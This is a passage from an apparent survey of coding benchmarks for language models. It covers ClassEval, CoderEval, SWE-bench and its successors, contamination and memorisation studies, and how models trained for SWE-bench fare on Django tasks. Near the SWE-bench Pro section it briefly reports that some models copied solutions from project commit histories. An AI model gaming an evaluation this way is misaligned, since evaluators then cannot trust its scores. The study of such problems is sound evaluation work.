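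Each model received a skeleton of the class, with the class name, method signatures and docstrings, and had to write all the methods. The program Pynguin generated the tests by searching for inputs that exercise as many paths through the original code as possible. The score for a class is the share of its tests that pass, so unlike pass@1 it gives partial credit.

The seven models passed 84 to 88% of the tests on ClassEval and 25 to 34% on the real classes. The next table gives the differences between each model's average scores, in percentage points.

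| Model | ClassEval minus seen classes | ClassEval minus unseen classes | Seen minus unseen (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 46.9 | 51.5 | 4.6 (−4.3 to 13.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.5 | 49.4 | −1.1 (−9.5 to 7.6) |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5 | 53.2 | −6.3 (−14.0 to 2.1) |
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 57.1 | −4.2 (−12.3 to 3.6) |
| GPT-OSS | 58.7 | 49.7 | −9.1 (−17.5 to −0.5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.3 | 49.7 | −4.6 (−12.9 to 3.8) |
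| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 50.0 | 44.0 | −6.1 (−14.4 to 2.8) |

### How much of the gap is contamination?

Six of the seven models did slightly better on the unseen classes than on the seen ones, and the average difference was about 4 points. The unseen classes are longer, averaging 188 lines against 74, which should have made them harder. Models that relied on remembering code from GitHub should have done better on the seen classes, so having seen similar code in training seems to have helped little, if at all.

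The "seen" label is approximate, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the closed models trained on, and CodeSearchNet contains separate functions, not whole classes. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the result as suggestive, not as a direct test of memorisation.

The comparison also can't detect contamination of ClassEval. Its tasks have been public since 2023, and the six models with known training cutoffs were all trained on data running into 2024. A model that had memorised the answers would score high on ClassEval and low on both sets of real classes, which is the pattern in the table. Measuring this effect would require newly written exercises in the style of ClassEval. The same doubt applies to HumanEval, which has been public for two years longer.

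ClassEval and the real classes also seem to test different things, since models make different types of error on them. The table shows the share of failures in each set that came from Python's most common errors.

| Error | Meaning | ClassEval | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | The code ran but gave a wrong result | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| AttributeError | The code used a value or method that an object doesn't have | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
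| TypeError | The code used a value of the wrong type or called a function wrongly | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| NameError | The code used a name that nothing defines | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Models' errors were mostly in logic on ClassEval, but on real classes they were mostly in how objects fit together. Rahman and colleagues see this as a weakness in object-oriented programming, but a model that isn't shown the rest of the project would make the same errors. One of their examples, a class from a web project, works out which subdomain a visitor has requested. Its first method consists of a single call to `get_domain()`, a function that is defined outside the class and doesn't appear in the skeleton.

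To check whether such dependencies explain the gap, the team compared classes that have few links to other code with classes that have many. The gap was only slightly smaller for classes with few links, which suggests that dependencies aren't the whole explanation. However, the team seems to have measured links in the code that the models wrote. If so, a class would look more independent than it was when a model failed to use a necessary part of the project. Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that no model saw any of the surrounding project, so their study can't fully separate a lack of skill from a lack of information.

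### Documentation and retrieved examples

With every docstring removed from the skeletons, scores were lower by an average of 2.1 points on the seen classes and 0.9 on the unseen ones, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Descriptions mattered much more on HumanEval, where DeepSeekCoder solved few problems without them in the round-trip experiments.

The method names may already reveal most of what a docstring would add. The tests may also check too little of what the descriptions specify. Rahman and colleagues warn that generated tests mainly show that code runs without error and may not confirm that its results are correct. If many of the passing tests require only that a plausible-looking object exists, a better description won't raise the score much.

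All seven models scored within five points of each other on ClassEval, but from there GPT-5's score fell 11 points more than Qwen 2.5 Coder's on the seen classes and 13 points more on the unseen ones. GPT-5 must therefore have scored lower on real classes than a much smaller model released almost a year earlier. It may be weak at this task, or it may write sound code that differs from what the tests expect. Someone choosing a model should look for other evidence before trusting this ranking.

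Retrieved examples helped a little more than documentation. For each unseen class, the team found the two most similar skeletons among the seen classes and added their full code to the prompt. Scores rose by an average of 4.3 points when the docstrings were incomplete, 3.6 when there were none and 1.6 when they were complete. The gains were statistically significant only with incomplete docstrings, and only for five of the seven models.

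These examples came from other projects, so they could show a common way of writing a class but not the names used in that class's own project. Among the three models whose errors changed most, AttributeErrors fell from 639 to 579, but failed imports rose from 2 to 7 because the models copied references to libraries that weren't there.

Access to the right project may help much more. Rahman and colleagues describe RepoClassBench, a 2024 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues in which models scored 24 to 34% on Python classes, similar to their scores here. Scores rose by 40 to 54 points when the models had tools for searching the repository and revising their code. Rahman and colleagues say the tools work around the models' weakness without fixing it. But the score with tools is more relevant to a developer whose coding assistant can search the project.

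### Functions that need the rest of the project

A standalone function uses only what comes with the programming language, as every function in HumanEval does. For *CoderEval*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind RealisticCodeBench, examined the 100 most popular Python projects and the 100 most popular Java projects on GitHub and found that more than 70% of the functions were not standalone. These functions used other parts of their class, file or project, or libraries that a programmer has to install. *DevEval* (2024) found nearly the same share, 73.8%, in 500 projects.

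CoderEval has 230 Python functions from 43 projects and 230 Java functions from 10. Engineers chose functions that developers often need and left out those with ten or more references to outside code. They also wrote new descriptions and added tests to cover every branch of the code where possible. The models tested were the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and two smaller models, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, each about a five-hundredth the size of the original GPT-3. For each function, the models received only its description and signature.

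| Model | Python, standalone | Python, dependent | Java, standalone | Java, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.9 | 15.5 | 64.9 | 19.7 |
| PanGu-Coder | 19.5 | 8.9 | 43.9 | 15.6 |
| CodeGen | 18.1 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 7.3 |

These pass@1 scores, in percent, are more than twice as high for standalone functions as for dependent ones in every case. Scores don't fall steadily as the dependency gets farther from the function. In Python, ChatGPT solved 21% of functions that needed something else in the same file but only 9% of those that needed something in the same class, so other differences between the functions must matter too. *CodeBenchGen* (2024), which turned code from GitHub into test tasks, found that scores also fell as the required code got longer or called more functions. CoderEval's Python functions average 32 lines, compared with 7.8 in HumanEval.

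CoderEval also includes HumanEval results, so we can estimate how much of ChatGPT's drop comes from dependencies. With five attempts per problem, ChatGPT solved 64.1% of HumanEval, 43.6% of CoderEval's standalone Python functions and 27.3% of all its Python functions. Of the total drop of 36.8 points, 20.5 occur between HumanEval and the standalone functions, and including functions with dependencies accounts for the other 16.3.

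The two small models instead scored higher on the standalone functions than on HumanEval. With five attempts, CodeGen solved 33.4% of the standalone functions and 19.8% of HumanEval, and PanGu-Coder solved 31.3% and 21.5%. The CoderEval paper attributes the pattern to the type of problem. The standalone functions are simpler and more practical, such as converting a number to text, while HumanEval is more algorithmic, which suits ChatGPT. Specialisation or contamination could also produce this pattern. The standalone scores come from only about 60 functions, so their standard errors are around 6 points, but ChatGPT's 20-point drop is too large to be mostly chance.

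The dependent functions also show that missing information can hide differences between models. In Java, with five attempts, ChatGPT beat PanGu-Coder by 59.4% to 15.9% on HumanEval, but by only 29.0% to 26.8% on CoderEval's dependent functions. Greater skill helps little when a model has to guess the names in a project it can't see. Giving models the project's code would test that skill more fairly, but it has to be the version available to the developer who wrote the function. *HumanEvo* (2024) points out that many benchmarks supply a later version, which can mislead a model about the code it has to work with.

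## Fixing reported issues across many repositories

Most of the experiments so far showed the model either a single file from the project or none of it. SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues released in October 2023, gives a coding agent a complete copy of the project's code and a problem report from GitHub, and the agent has to change the code to fix the problem. AI companies came to quote SWE-bench scores with each new model, as they had once done with HumanEval.

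SWE-bench tasks are much closer to a programmer's daily work than HumanEval's. But they come from only 12 projects, all in Python, so SWE-bench scores may not predict how well an agent would do on other software either.

### From an old bug to a test task

Developers usually submit a fix for a reported issue as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review before accepting it. Jimenez and colleagues collected accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. For each one, they restored the project to its state just before the fix. The developers' code change is the reference solution, and their tests are used to check other solutions. At least one test must fail on the old code and pass after the fix. Tests that pass both before and after the fix show whether a repair has broken something else. The agent never sees the tests, and it solves the task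 only if its own changes, called a patch, pass all of them.

The full set has 2,294 tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI released a subset of 500, SWE-bench Verified, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The review made the tasks fairer but not more varied, and 46% of those in Verified come from Django, a framework for building websites. If an agent improved by 20 points on Django and not at all on the other 11 projects, its total would rise by 9 points, which would look like a broad improvement.

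### Why OpenAI stopped using Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it cited unfair tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI had engineers re-examine 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation detail. For example, one issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer chose and the issue doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the audited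 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out.

About 82 tasks in Verified, or 16%, are faulty, so an agent that relied only on the issue and the code would probably score at most 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The first sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. All three reproduced details of some fixes from memory, and Gemini did so for one task when given little more than its ID. OpenAI published examples but no count, so its audit doesn't show how many points memorization added to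 the models' scores.

### SetUpAgent: installing old software automatically

SWE-bench has few projects because preparing each one takes a lot of work. Running a project's old tests requires installing the project as it was at the time, with matching versions of Python and every library it uses. Jimenez and colleagues did this by hand. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) introduced SetUpAgent, a program that automates it in three phases.

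1. **Finding the commands.** SetUpAgent reads the required Python version from the project's configuration files or has a language model infer it. The language model then picks out installation and test commands from the README, the contributors' guide, the settings for the project's automatic test runs, and linked web pages. SetUpAgent allows only library versions that existed when the issue appeared, since later ones may not work with the old code.
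2. **Running and repairing them.** It runs the commands in a clean, isolated environment. If one fails, the language model reads the error message, decides whether the Python version, the installation or the test command is to blame, and proposes a correction, such as adding a missing library. This can happen up to four times.
3. **Checking the result.** The language model judges from the output whether the tests really ran. SetUpAgent then extracts the result of each test and accepts the installation if at least 95% of them pass. It saves the successful commands as a starting point for other versions of the same project.

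The repair phase made the largest difference. In one experiment, SetUpAgent installed 44 of 154 candidate projects with repairs and only 11 without them. It spent about 30 seconds on each project.

Vergopoulos and colleagues used it to build two new sets of tasks. For SWEE-Bench, they started from the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages and took at most ten pull requests from each project. For SWA-Bench, they started from 475 projects, mostly from a list of applications (programs that people run directly, rather than libraries that other programs call), and took at most 50 pull requests from each. The table compares the two sets with SWE-bench. The last four rows are averages.

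| | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench | SWA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 366 | 44 |
| Tasks | 2,294 | 885 | 535 |
| Lines of code in the project | 321,000 | 14,800 | 112,000 |
| Words in the issue | 181 | 125 | 240 |
| Files changed by the fix | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Lines changed by the fix | 41 | 170 | 104 |

Two projects supply more than half of SWE-bench's tasks. The largest project in SWA-Bench supplies 8% of its tasks, and the largest in SWEE-Bench supplies 1%. SWE-bench's projects are also far more popular than SWEE-Bench's, with a median of 16,000 GitHub stars against 365.

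Both new sets favour software that is easy to install, because SetUpAgent failed on 71% of the candidate projects for SWA-Bench and 78% of those for SWEE-Bench. Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five failures and found that three projects documented only one way to run their tests, using Docker containers, which SetUpAgent doesn't support. Many business applications depend on several services running side by side, so they are probably underrepresented. About 30% of SWA-Bench's tasks come from libraries, such as Pillow (for images) and click (for command-line tools), rather than applications.

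### How far success rates moved

Vergopoulos and colleagues compared the sets by running AutoCodeRover, an agent program that had scored well on SWE-bench, with three models from 2024. It attempted 535 tasks from each set, and the table shows the percentage it solved.

| Model | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench | SWA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6 | 15.1 | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
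| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 |

The paper reports success rates up to 40% lower than on SWE-bench. The largest drop is GPT-4o's on SWA-Bench, 6.4 points, which is about three standard errors and so unlikely to be due to chance. Haiku's drop of 2.8 points is only 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain it. GPT-4o-mini did no worse on the new sets than on SWE-bench.

For someone choosing a model, the lower scores are less of a problem than the fact that some models' scores drop more than others'. GPT-4o leads GPT-4o-mini by 8.4 points on SWE-bench but by only 1.8 on SWA-Bench, which is too small a gap to tell which is better. A team that builds applications might pay for the larger model and gain almost nothing.

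Larger fixes explain part of the difference between the sets. In all three, GPT-4o did worse the more lines the reference fix changed, with rank correlations of −0.28 to −0.40. But SWEE-Bench has the largest fixes, and GPT-4o scored nearly as well there as on SWE-bench. Its codebases are much smaller, which makes the right file easier to find and may have offset the larger fixes. A project's age and number of stars had no clear relation to success.

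Vergopoulos and colleagues also suspect contamination, because GPT-4o solved 12.2% of the SWA-Bench tasks that date from before its training cutoff and 7.2% of the later ones. If the true rates were equal, a drop this large would occur by chance 2.65% of the time. However, they ran the same comparison for three models on two sets, and at least one of six such comparisons would produce a result this unlikely by chance about 15% of the time. Even on the older tasks, GPT-4o scored well below its 16.6% on SWE-bench, so training on those particular fixes can't fully explain the gap between the two benchmarks.

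### New issues in familiar and unfamiliar projects

In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used a similar automatic method to build SWE-bench-Live, a set of 1,319 issues reported between January 2024 and April 2025 in 93 Python projects. Eight of these projects are also in SWE-bench. They tested the OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new issues and on SWE-bench Verified. In *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents*, Xiang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the same combination on Rust issues, though their settings may have differed.

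| Task set | Projects | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 500 | 43.2% |
| SWE-bench-Live, projects also in SWE-bench | 8 | 216 | 23.0% |
| SWE-bench-Live, other projects | 85 | 1,103 | 18.9% |
| Rust-SWE-bench | 34 | 500 | 21.2% |

Zhang and colleagues take the difference between 23.0% and 18.9% as a sign that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench's projects. The evidence for this is thin, because the 4.1-point difference has a standard error of at least 3.1 points.

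The much larger fall, from 43.2% to 23.0%, occurs within projects that SWE-bench already covers, so unfamiliar projects can't be the cause. The new issues need larger fixes, averaging 103 lines. OpenAI's reviewers checked Verified for unfair tests, but no engineer did this for the new issues. The agent may also have memorised some of Verified's older fixes. The mix of projects differs too, because SWE-bench-Live has no Django tasks.

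### Success by repository

Zhang and colleagues plotted a success rate for each of the 93 projects. Projects with fewer than 100 files and fewer than 20,000 lines of code often had rates above 20%, while those with more than 500 files rarely exceeded 5%. But most of the individual rates are too uncertain to use. Conan, a package manager, has 136 tasks and matplotlib, a plotting library, has 85, but 61 of the projects have ten or fewer. With ten tasks, a rate of 20% has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

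The large projects from SWE-bench seem to be exceptions to the rule about size. Of the 216 tasks from familiar projects, 183 come from matplotlib, pylint, Sphinx and SymPy, which all have more than 500 files. The agent solved about 50 of the 216. Even if it solved all 33 tasks from the smaller projects, it would still have solved about 9% of those from the large ones, and the true figure is probably much higher. This is better evidence that familiarity helps than the 4-point difference in averages is.

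*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with at most 100 from each so that no project dominates. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, an average of 66 per project, and covers Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Every model solved less than 10% of the tasks on some of these projects, while some models solved more than half on others. Rates of 10% and 50% on 66 tasks have standard errors of about 4 and 6 points, so chance can't explain a difference of 40 points. In these runs, which had a spending limit of $2 per task, the best model solved 25.9% of tasks overall, but that average would have been a poor guide to its performance on most of the 11 projects. The strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had more consistent results across projects than the smaller models, which solved almost no tasks on some.

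Another part of SWE-bench Pro has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups, which the models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-5 scored 15.7% on these tasks, compared with 25.9% on the public ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%, compared with 22.7%. Six model settings, including GPT-5 at two levels of effort, have scores on both parts, and their ranks have a correlation of 0.77. If both parts had the same spending limit, the models ranked in a fairly similar order on private code but scored lower.

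Scores also depend on how much detail the task description contains. Deng and colleagues added requirements to every issue, including the names that the hidden tests use. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Part of that drop came from correct fixes that failed the tests because they used other names. Developers rarely write such complete reports, but they also don't reject a working fix over a function name they never specified.

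OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up on Verified, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then, the best score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4%, and a panel of engineers found 34.1%. Some of the broken tasks have lenient tests that accept incomplete fixes. But by the automated count, 23% of all tasks have other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading descriptions, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of those too. It may have guessed the expected details or seen the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because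 some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

### What makes an issue hard to fix

With enough tasks, one can estimate how much of an agent's success depends on the project. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analysed 45,769 tasks from 1,553 projects, drawn from a collection of 51,000 tasks. One agent, OpenHands with the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each task 4.8 times on average. It solved half of the tasks on every attempt and a third on none.

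Al-Haque and Johnson described each task with 54 measurements. Thirteen describe the reference patch, such as the number of lines it deletes and how many separate places it edits. Fourteen describe the repository, such as its number of files and folders. The other 27 describe the text of the issue, such as its length and how many ambiguous pronouns it has. They trained a statistical model on 80% of the tasks to predict the agent's success rate and tested it on the rest.

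| Measurements used | Share of the variance in success explained |
|---|---|
| Patch | 37.5% |
| Repository | 35.0% |
| Issue text | 2.5% |
| Patch and repository | 40.1% |
| All three | 40.6% |

The shares explained by the patch and the repository separately add up to 72.5%, but together they explain only 40.1%, so most of their information overlaps. Adding the repository predictors to the patch predictors raises the share explained by less than 3 points. The three strongest predictors of failure all concern the patch: many deleted lines, many separate edits, and long stretches of unchanged code between the edits. The number of top-level folders in the repository came fourth.

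The repository's 35% is better evidence that success differs greatly between projects than that large repositories cause failure. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the tasks at random, so most projects probably had tasks in both the training and the test data. Fourteen measurements are nearly enough to identify a project, so the statistical model could have learned which projects are easy without learning which properties make them easy. The figure may also reflect where the tasks came from. Four fifths of them are from SWE-Smith, which has artificial bugs in a fairly small number of projects, and the rest are real issues from many more projects. If the artificial bugs are easier to fix, identifying the project would help predict success for that reason too.

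Developers deciding whether to give an issue to an agent can measure the repository and read the issue, but they can't use the patch measurements because the patch doesn't exist yet. The 27 measurements capture grammar and ambiguity but not whether the issue contains the necessary facts, so a good description may help more than the low figure for issue text suggests. Vergopoulos and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better when the issue named the files that needed fixing, and in SWE-bench Pro the added requirements tripled GPT-5's score. Wording also had more influence on tasks of medium difficulty. At least one language measurement was among the five most important predictors for 70% of those tasks, compared with 27% of the easiest and 7% of the hardest.

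All these results come from one agent, and a different agent might search a large repository more effectively. More than half of the variance remains unexplained, and probably only a small part of that is luck, since 82% of the tasks had the same outcome on every attempt.

### Finding bugs without a report

Agents score very low on a recent benchmark with much more varied projects than SWE-bench, which seems at first to show that they fail almost completely outside SWE-bench. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) collected 4,068 bugs from 100 repositories in 22 programming languages. The repositories include those of the numerical library NumPy, the database DuckDB and the proof language Lean. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs. Claude Opus 5, which solves 95% of HumanEval+, fixed 1.3%.

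These scores are low because the agent receives no issue reports. For each project, Lieret and colleagues found the point in its history with the most known bugs. They gave the agent the code from that point and asked it to find and fix every bug. To test how much the missing reports mattered, they gave two OpenAI models more information on 20 of the repositories, which contain 684 bugs.

| Information given to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
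|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to fix | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Lines to fix | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Issue reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue reports and lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

With the reports, Sol fixed three quarters of the bugs, even though it had to handle all of a project's bugs in one run. Agents from 2025 solved about a fifth of the issues in SWE-bench-Live and Rust-SWE-bench, so performance on varied projects has improved greatly. The bugs in SWE-sweep may also be easier to repair once someone has described them, since the median fix changes 7 lines, compared with 24 in SWE-bench-Live.

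Sol's lead over Luna depends heavily on the form of the task. It is 38 points when both models receive all the reports at once, but only 4 when they work on one bug at a time and are told where it is. A team that gives its agent one well-described bug at a time might do just as well with Luna, which cost $2 per repository in the main experiment, compared with $72 for Sol.

The 4.7% also understates how useful an unguided search could be. An agent gets no credit for fixing a real bug that isn't on the list, and if it breaks one test in the project's original suite, it loses credit for every bug in that project. Lieret and colleagues kept only bugs that three language models agreed were recognisable from the repository alone, and human reviewers mostly confirmed this for a sample of 50. But recognising a bug when someone points it out is much easier than finding it among hundreds of thousands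 of lines of code.

Success also varied widely between repositories. Sol's median score was 3.0% and its highest was 55%. It fixed 13.4% of the bugs in repositories with fewer than 100,000 lines of code and 1.2% in those with more than 500,000. The agent had the same limits of 1,000 steps and 12 hours in every repository, so it could examine a much smaller share of a large one. Size matters mostly because the agent has to search for the bugs, so it should matter less when a report already points to the problem.

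### Learned or memorised?

OpenAI showed that models remember some of the fixes in Verified, but not how much this raises their scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) tried to measure this effect by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and classes, changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote some of the code without changing what it does. Django's class `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent worked with the new names while a program translated its commands back, so its fixes could still be checked with the original tests. The table gives the percentage of Verified tasks solved.

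| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |

Gemini's 14.4-point drop isn't comparable with the others, because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6 to 7 points. Rewording the issues had almost no effect.

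Poor names, rather than memory, could explain the drop. Good names tell a programmer what code does, and `LedgerSuite` doesn't describe a set of database queries. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 newer tasks that GPT-5.4-mini couldn't have seen in training. It solved 17.27% of them, or 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. This is useful evidence, but the sample is small enough that chance could hide an effect. On Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise, and the same proportion here would be only four or five tasks.

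Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether the models had memorized the tasks. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece, without showing any code, and checked whether the model's output included details they hadn't revealed. Each model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual patch or its tests.

Even if memory explains the whole drop, its effect is much smaller than the differences between benchmarks. The full disguise lowered the scores of the three models that attempted all of Verified by 6 to 11 points, while an earlier model scored 24 points lower on SWE-bench-Live than on Verified. With the disguise, DeepSeek still scored far above the two GPT models, whose scores remained close together. Familiarity seems to have raised these scores more than it changed the models' order.

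Familiarity with a project is also different from having memorised an answer. One Django task concerns a method that the framework wrongly overwrites. With the original names, the agent's familiarity with Django narrowed the search, and it needed 37 actions. With the names disguised, it explored for much longer and needed 217, but produced the same patch. Developers who work on Django benefit from the model's familiarity with its layout, so the undisguised score is more realistic for them, but a company with private code can't expect that advantage.

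## One project, several kinds of task: the Django study

Within a single project, developers write new functions, finish half-written ones and repair broken ones, and a model that does one of these well may do another badly. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), mostly at the programming-tools company JetBrains, varied the task but kept to one project, Django. They chose it because nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django. If training a model for SWE-bench makes it better at programming in general, the benefit should be easiest to find in other work on Django.

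### Three tasks from one version of Django

The team searched Django 4.0.4, from April 2022, for methods that the project's own tests could check. They replaced each method's body with `return None` and ran the whole test suite. The tests that then failed became the oracle for that method. If none failed, they dropped the method. As with the deletion check in the round-trip study, a subtle mistake may still pass.

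This left 3,180 methods for training and 359 for testing. A method often resembles the version it replaces in a parent class, so the team kept each class on the same side of the split as its ancestors and descendants. The test methods have a median length of four lines, and each appears in three tasks.

| Task | What the model sees | What it must write |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The method's signature, a description and the rest of the file | The whole method |
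| Completion | The file up to about halfway through the method, with no description | The rest of the method |
| Repair | The file with one broken method, and the error output of the failing tests | A corrected method |

Django's developers had left 78% of the test methods undocumented. The team used DeepSeek-R1 to describe every method's purpose, inputs, outputs and side effects in a uniform format. For the repair task, 298 of the broken methods are failed attempts by Qwen3 models of three sizes. The models wrote the other 61 correctly, so the team broke those by shuffling parts of the code.

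Each model answered each task once, without agent software, and always gave its most probable output. A score of 60% on 359 tasks has a standard error of 2.6 points. The team also tested the models on 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithmic exercises. LiveCodeBench is the study's closest equivalent to HumanEval, which the team didn't run.

### The order of models changes with the task

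Shibaev and colleagues compared two open models from Alibaba, taking the SWE-bench scores from earlier reports. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Generation | Completion | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 | 28.2 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 |

Qwen3 is far ahead on both public benchmarks but 17 points behind on completion, a gap of more than four standard errors. On generation and repair, the two models' scores are too close to tell which is better. Someone who used either benchmark to choose a model for finishing half-written Django methods would have picked the worse one. The team calls this evidence suggestive because it comes from one pair of models.

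Their appendix has more. To check that the tasks were solvable, they ran eight commercial models.

| Model | Generation | Completion | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.0 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4 | 78.3 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.8 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 84.7 | 78.0 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0 | 51.3 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
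| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.7 | 58.8 | 61.6 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are within two points of each other on generation and completion, but GPT-5 leads by 19 points on repair. The paper's text places this lead on completion, which doesn't match its table. Across the eight models, the rank correlation is 0.55 between generation and completion, 0.26 between generation and repair, and 0.17 between completion and repair. With so few models, these figures are very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for 0.26 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8.

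Splitting the variance as for DomainEval shows more firmly that these models have different strengths across kinds of task, even within one project. The kind of task accounts for 45% of the variance and the models' averages for 34%. The remainder is 22%, while random error would produce only about 3%. In DomainEval, where the subject varied and the kind of task stayed the same, the remainder was only 3%, which chance could explain.

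Some of those strengths may have little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for almost half of the remainder, mainly because it scored 51% on completion, lower than the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In the completion task, a model must return only the missing lines, correctly indented, so a model that repeats the start of the method fails even if its code is good.

### Seven models trained for SWE-bench

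The main experiment uses seven publicly released models that other teams made by training an open model further on issue fixing. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points.

| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
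| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven models gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench. On the four other tests, 18 of their 28 scores fell and 10 rose. DeepSWE-Preview improved on three of the four, and no other model improved on more than two. The paper reports that five models got worse on most of the tests, but its table shows four. The two R2EGym models each improved on two and got worse on two.

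These results are good evidence that the SWE-bench gains didn't carry over, but weaker evidence that the training did harm. Shibaev and colleagues report that OpenHands LM and SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes ignored the required format. Those two models account for 87% of the net loss on the Django tasks. Among the other five, nine scores rose and eleven fell, and the average change on the Django tasks was −1.6 points. Generation improved for six of the seven models, while completion and repair each got worse for six. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the four models built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B share one set of baseline scores, so chance error in the baseline would shift all four models' changes in the same direction.

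The team also traced how individual answers changed after training. Across the three Django tasks, the share of correct answers fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. Of the answers that went from right to wrong, 47% had a format or indentation error. For example, SWE-agent-LM-7B wrapped its code in tags meant for an agent program, which made 113 previously correct answers on the generation task impossible to run. The other 53% include wrong results and syntax errors, and confusion about format could have caused some of the syntax errors too.

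### Learning to program or learning to be an agent

SWE-bench requires a model to work through an agent program, while in the Django tasks the model writes code directly. Shibaev and colleagues therefore repeated the generation task with SWE-agent. The model was given the file's location but not its contents, and was allowed ten steps. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Asked directly | Through SWE-agent |
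|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9 | 0.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1 | 8.6 |
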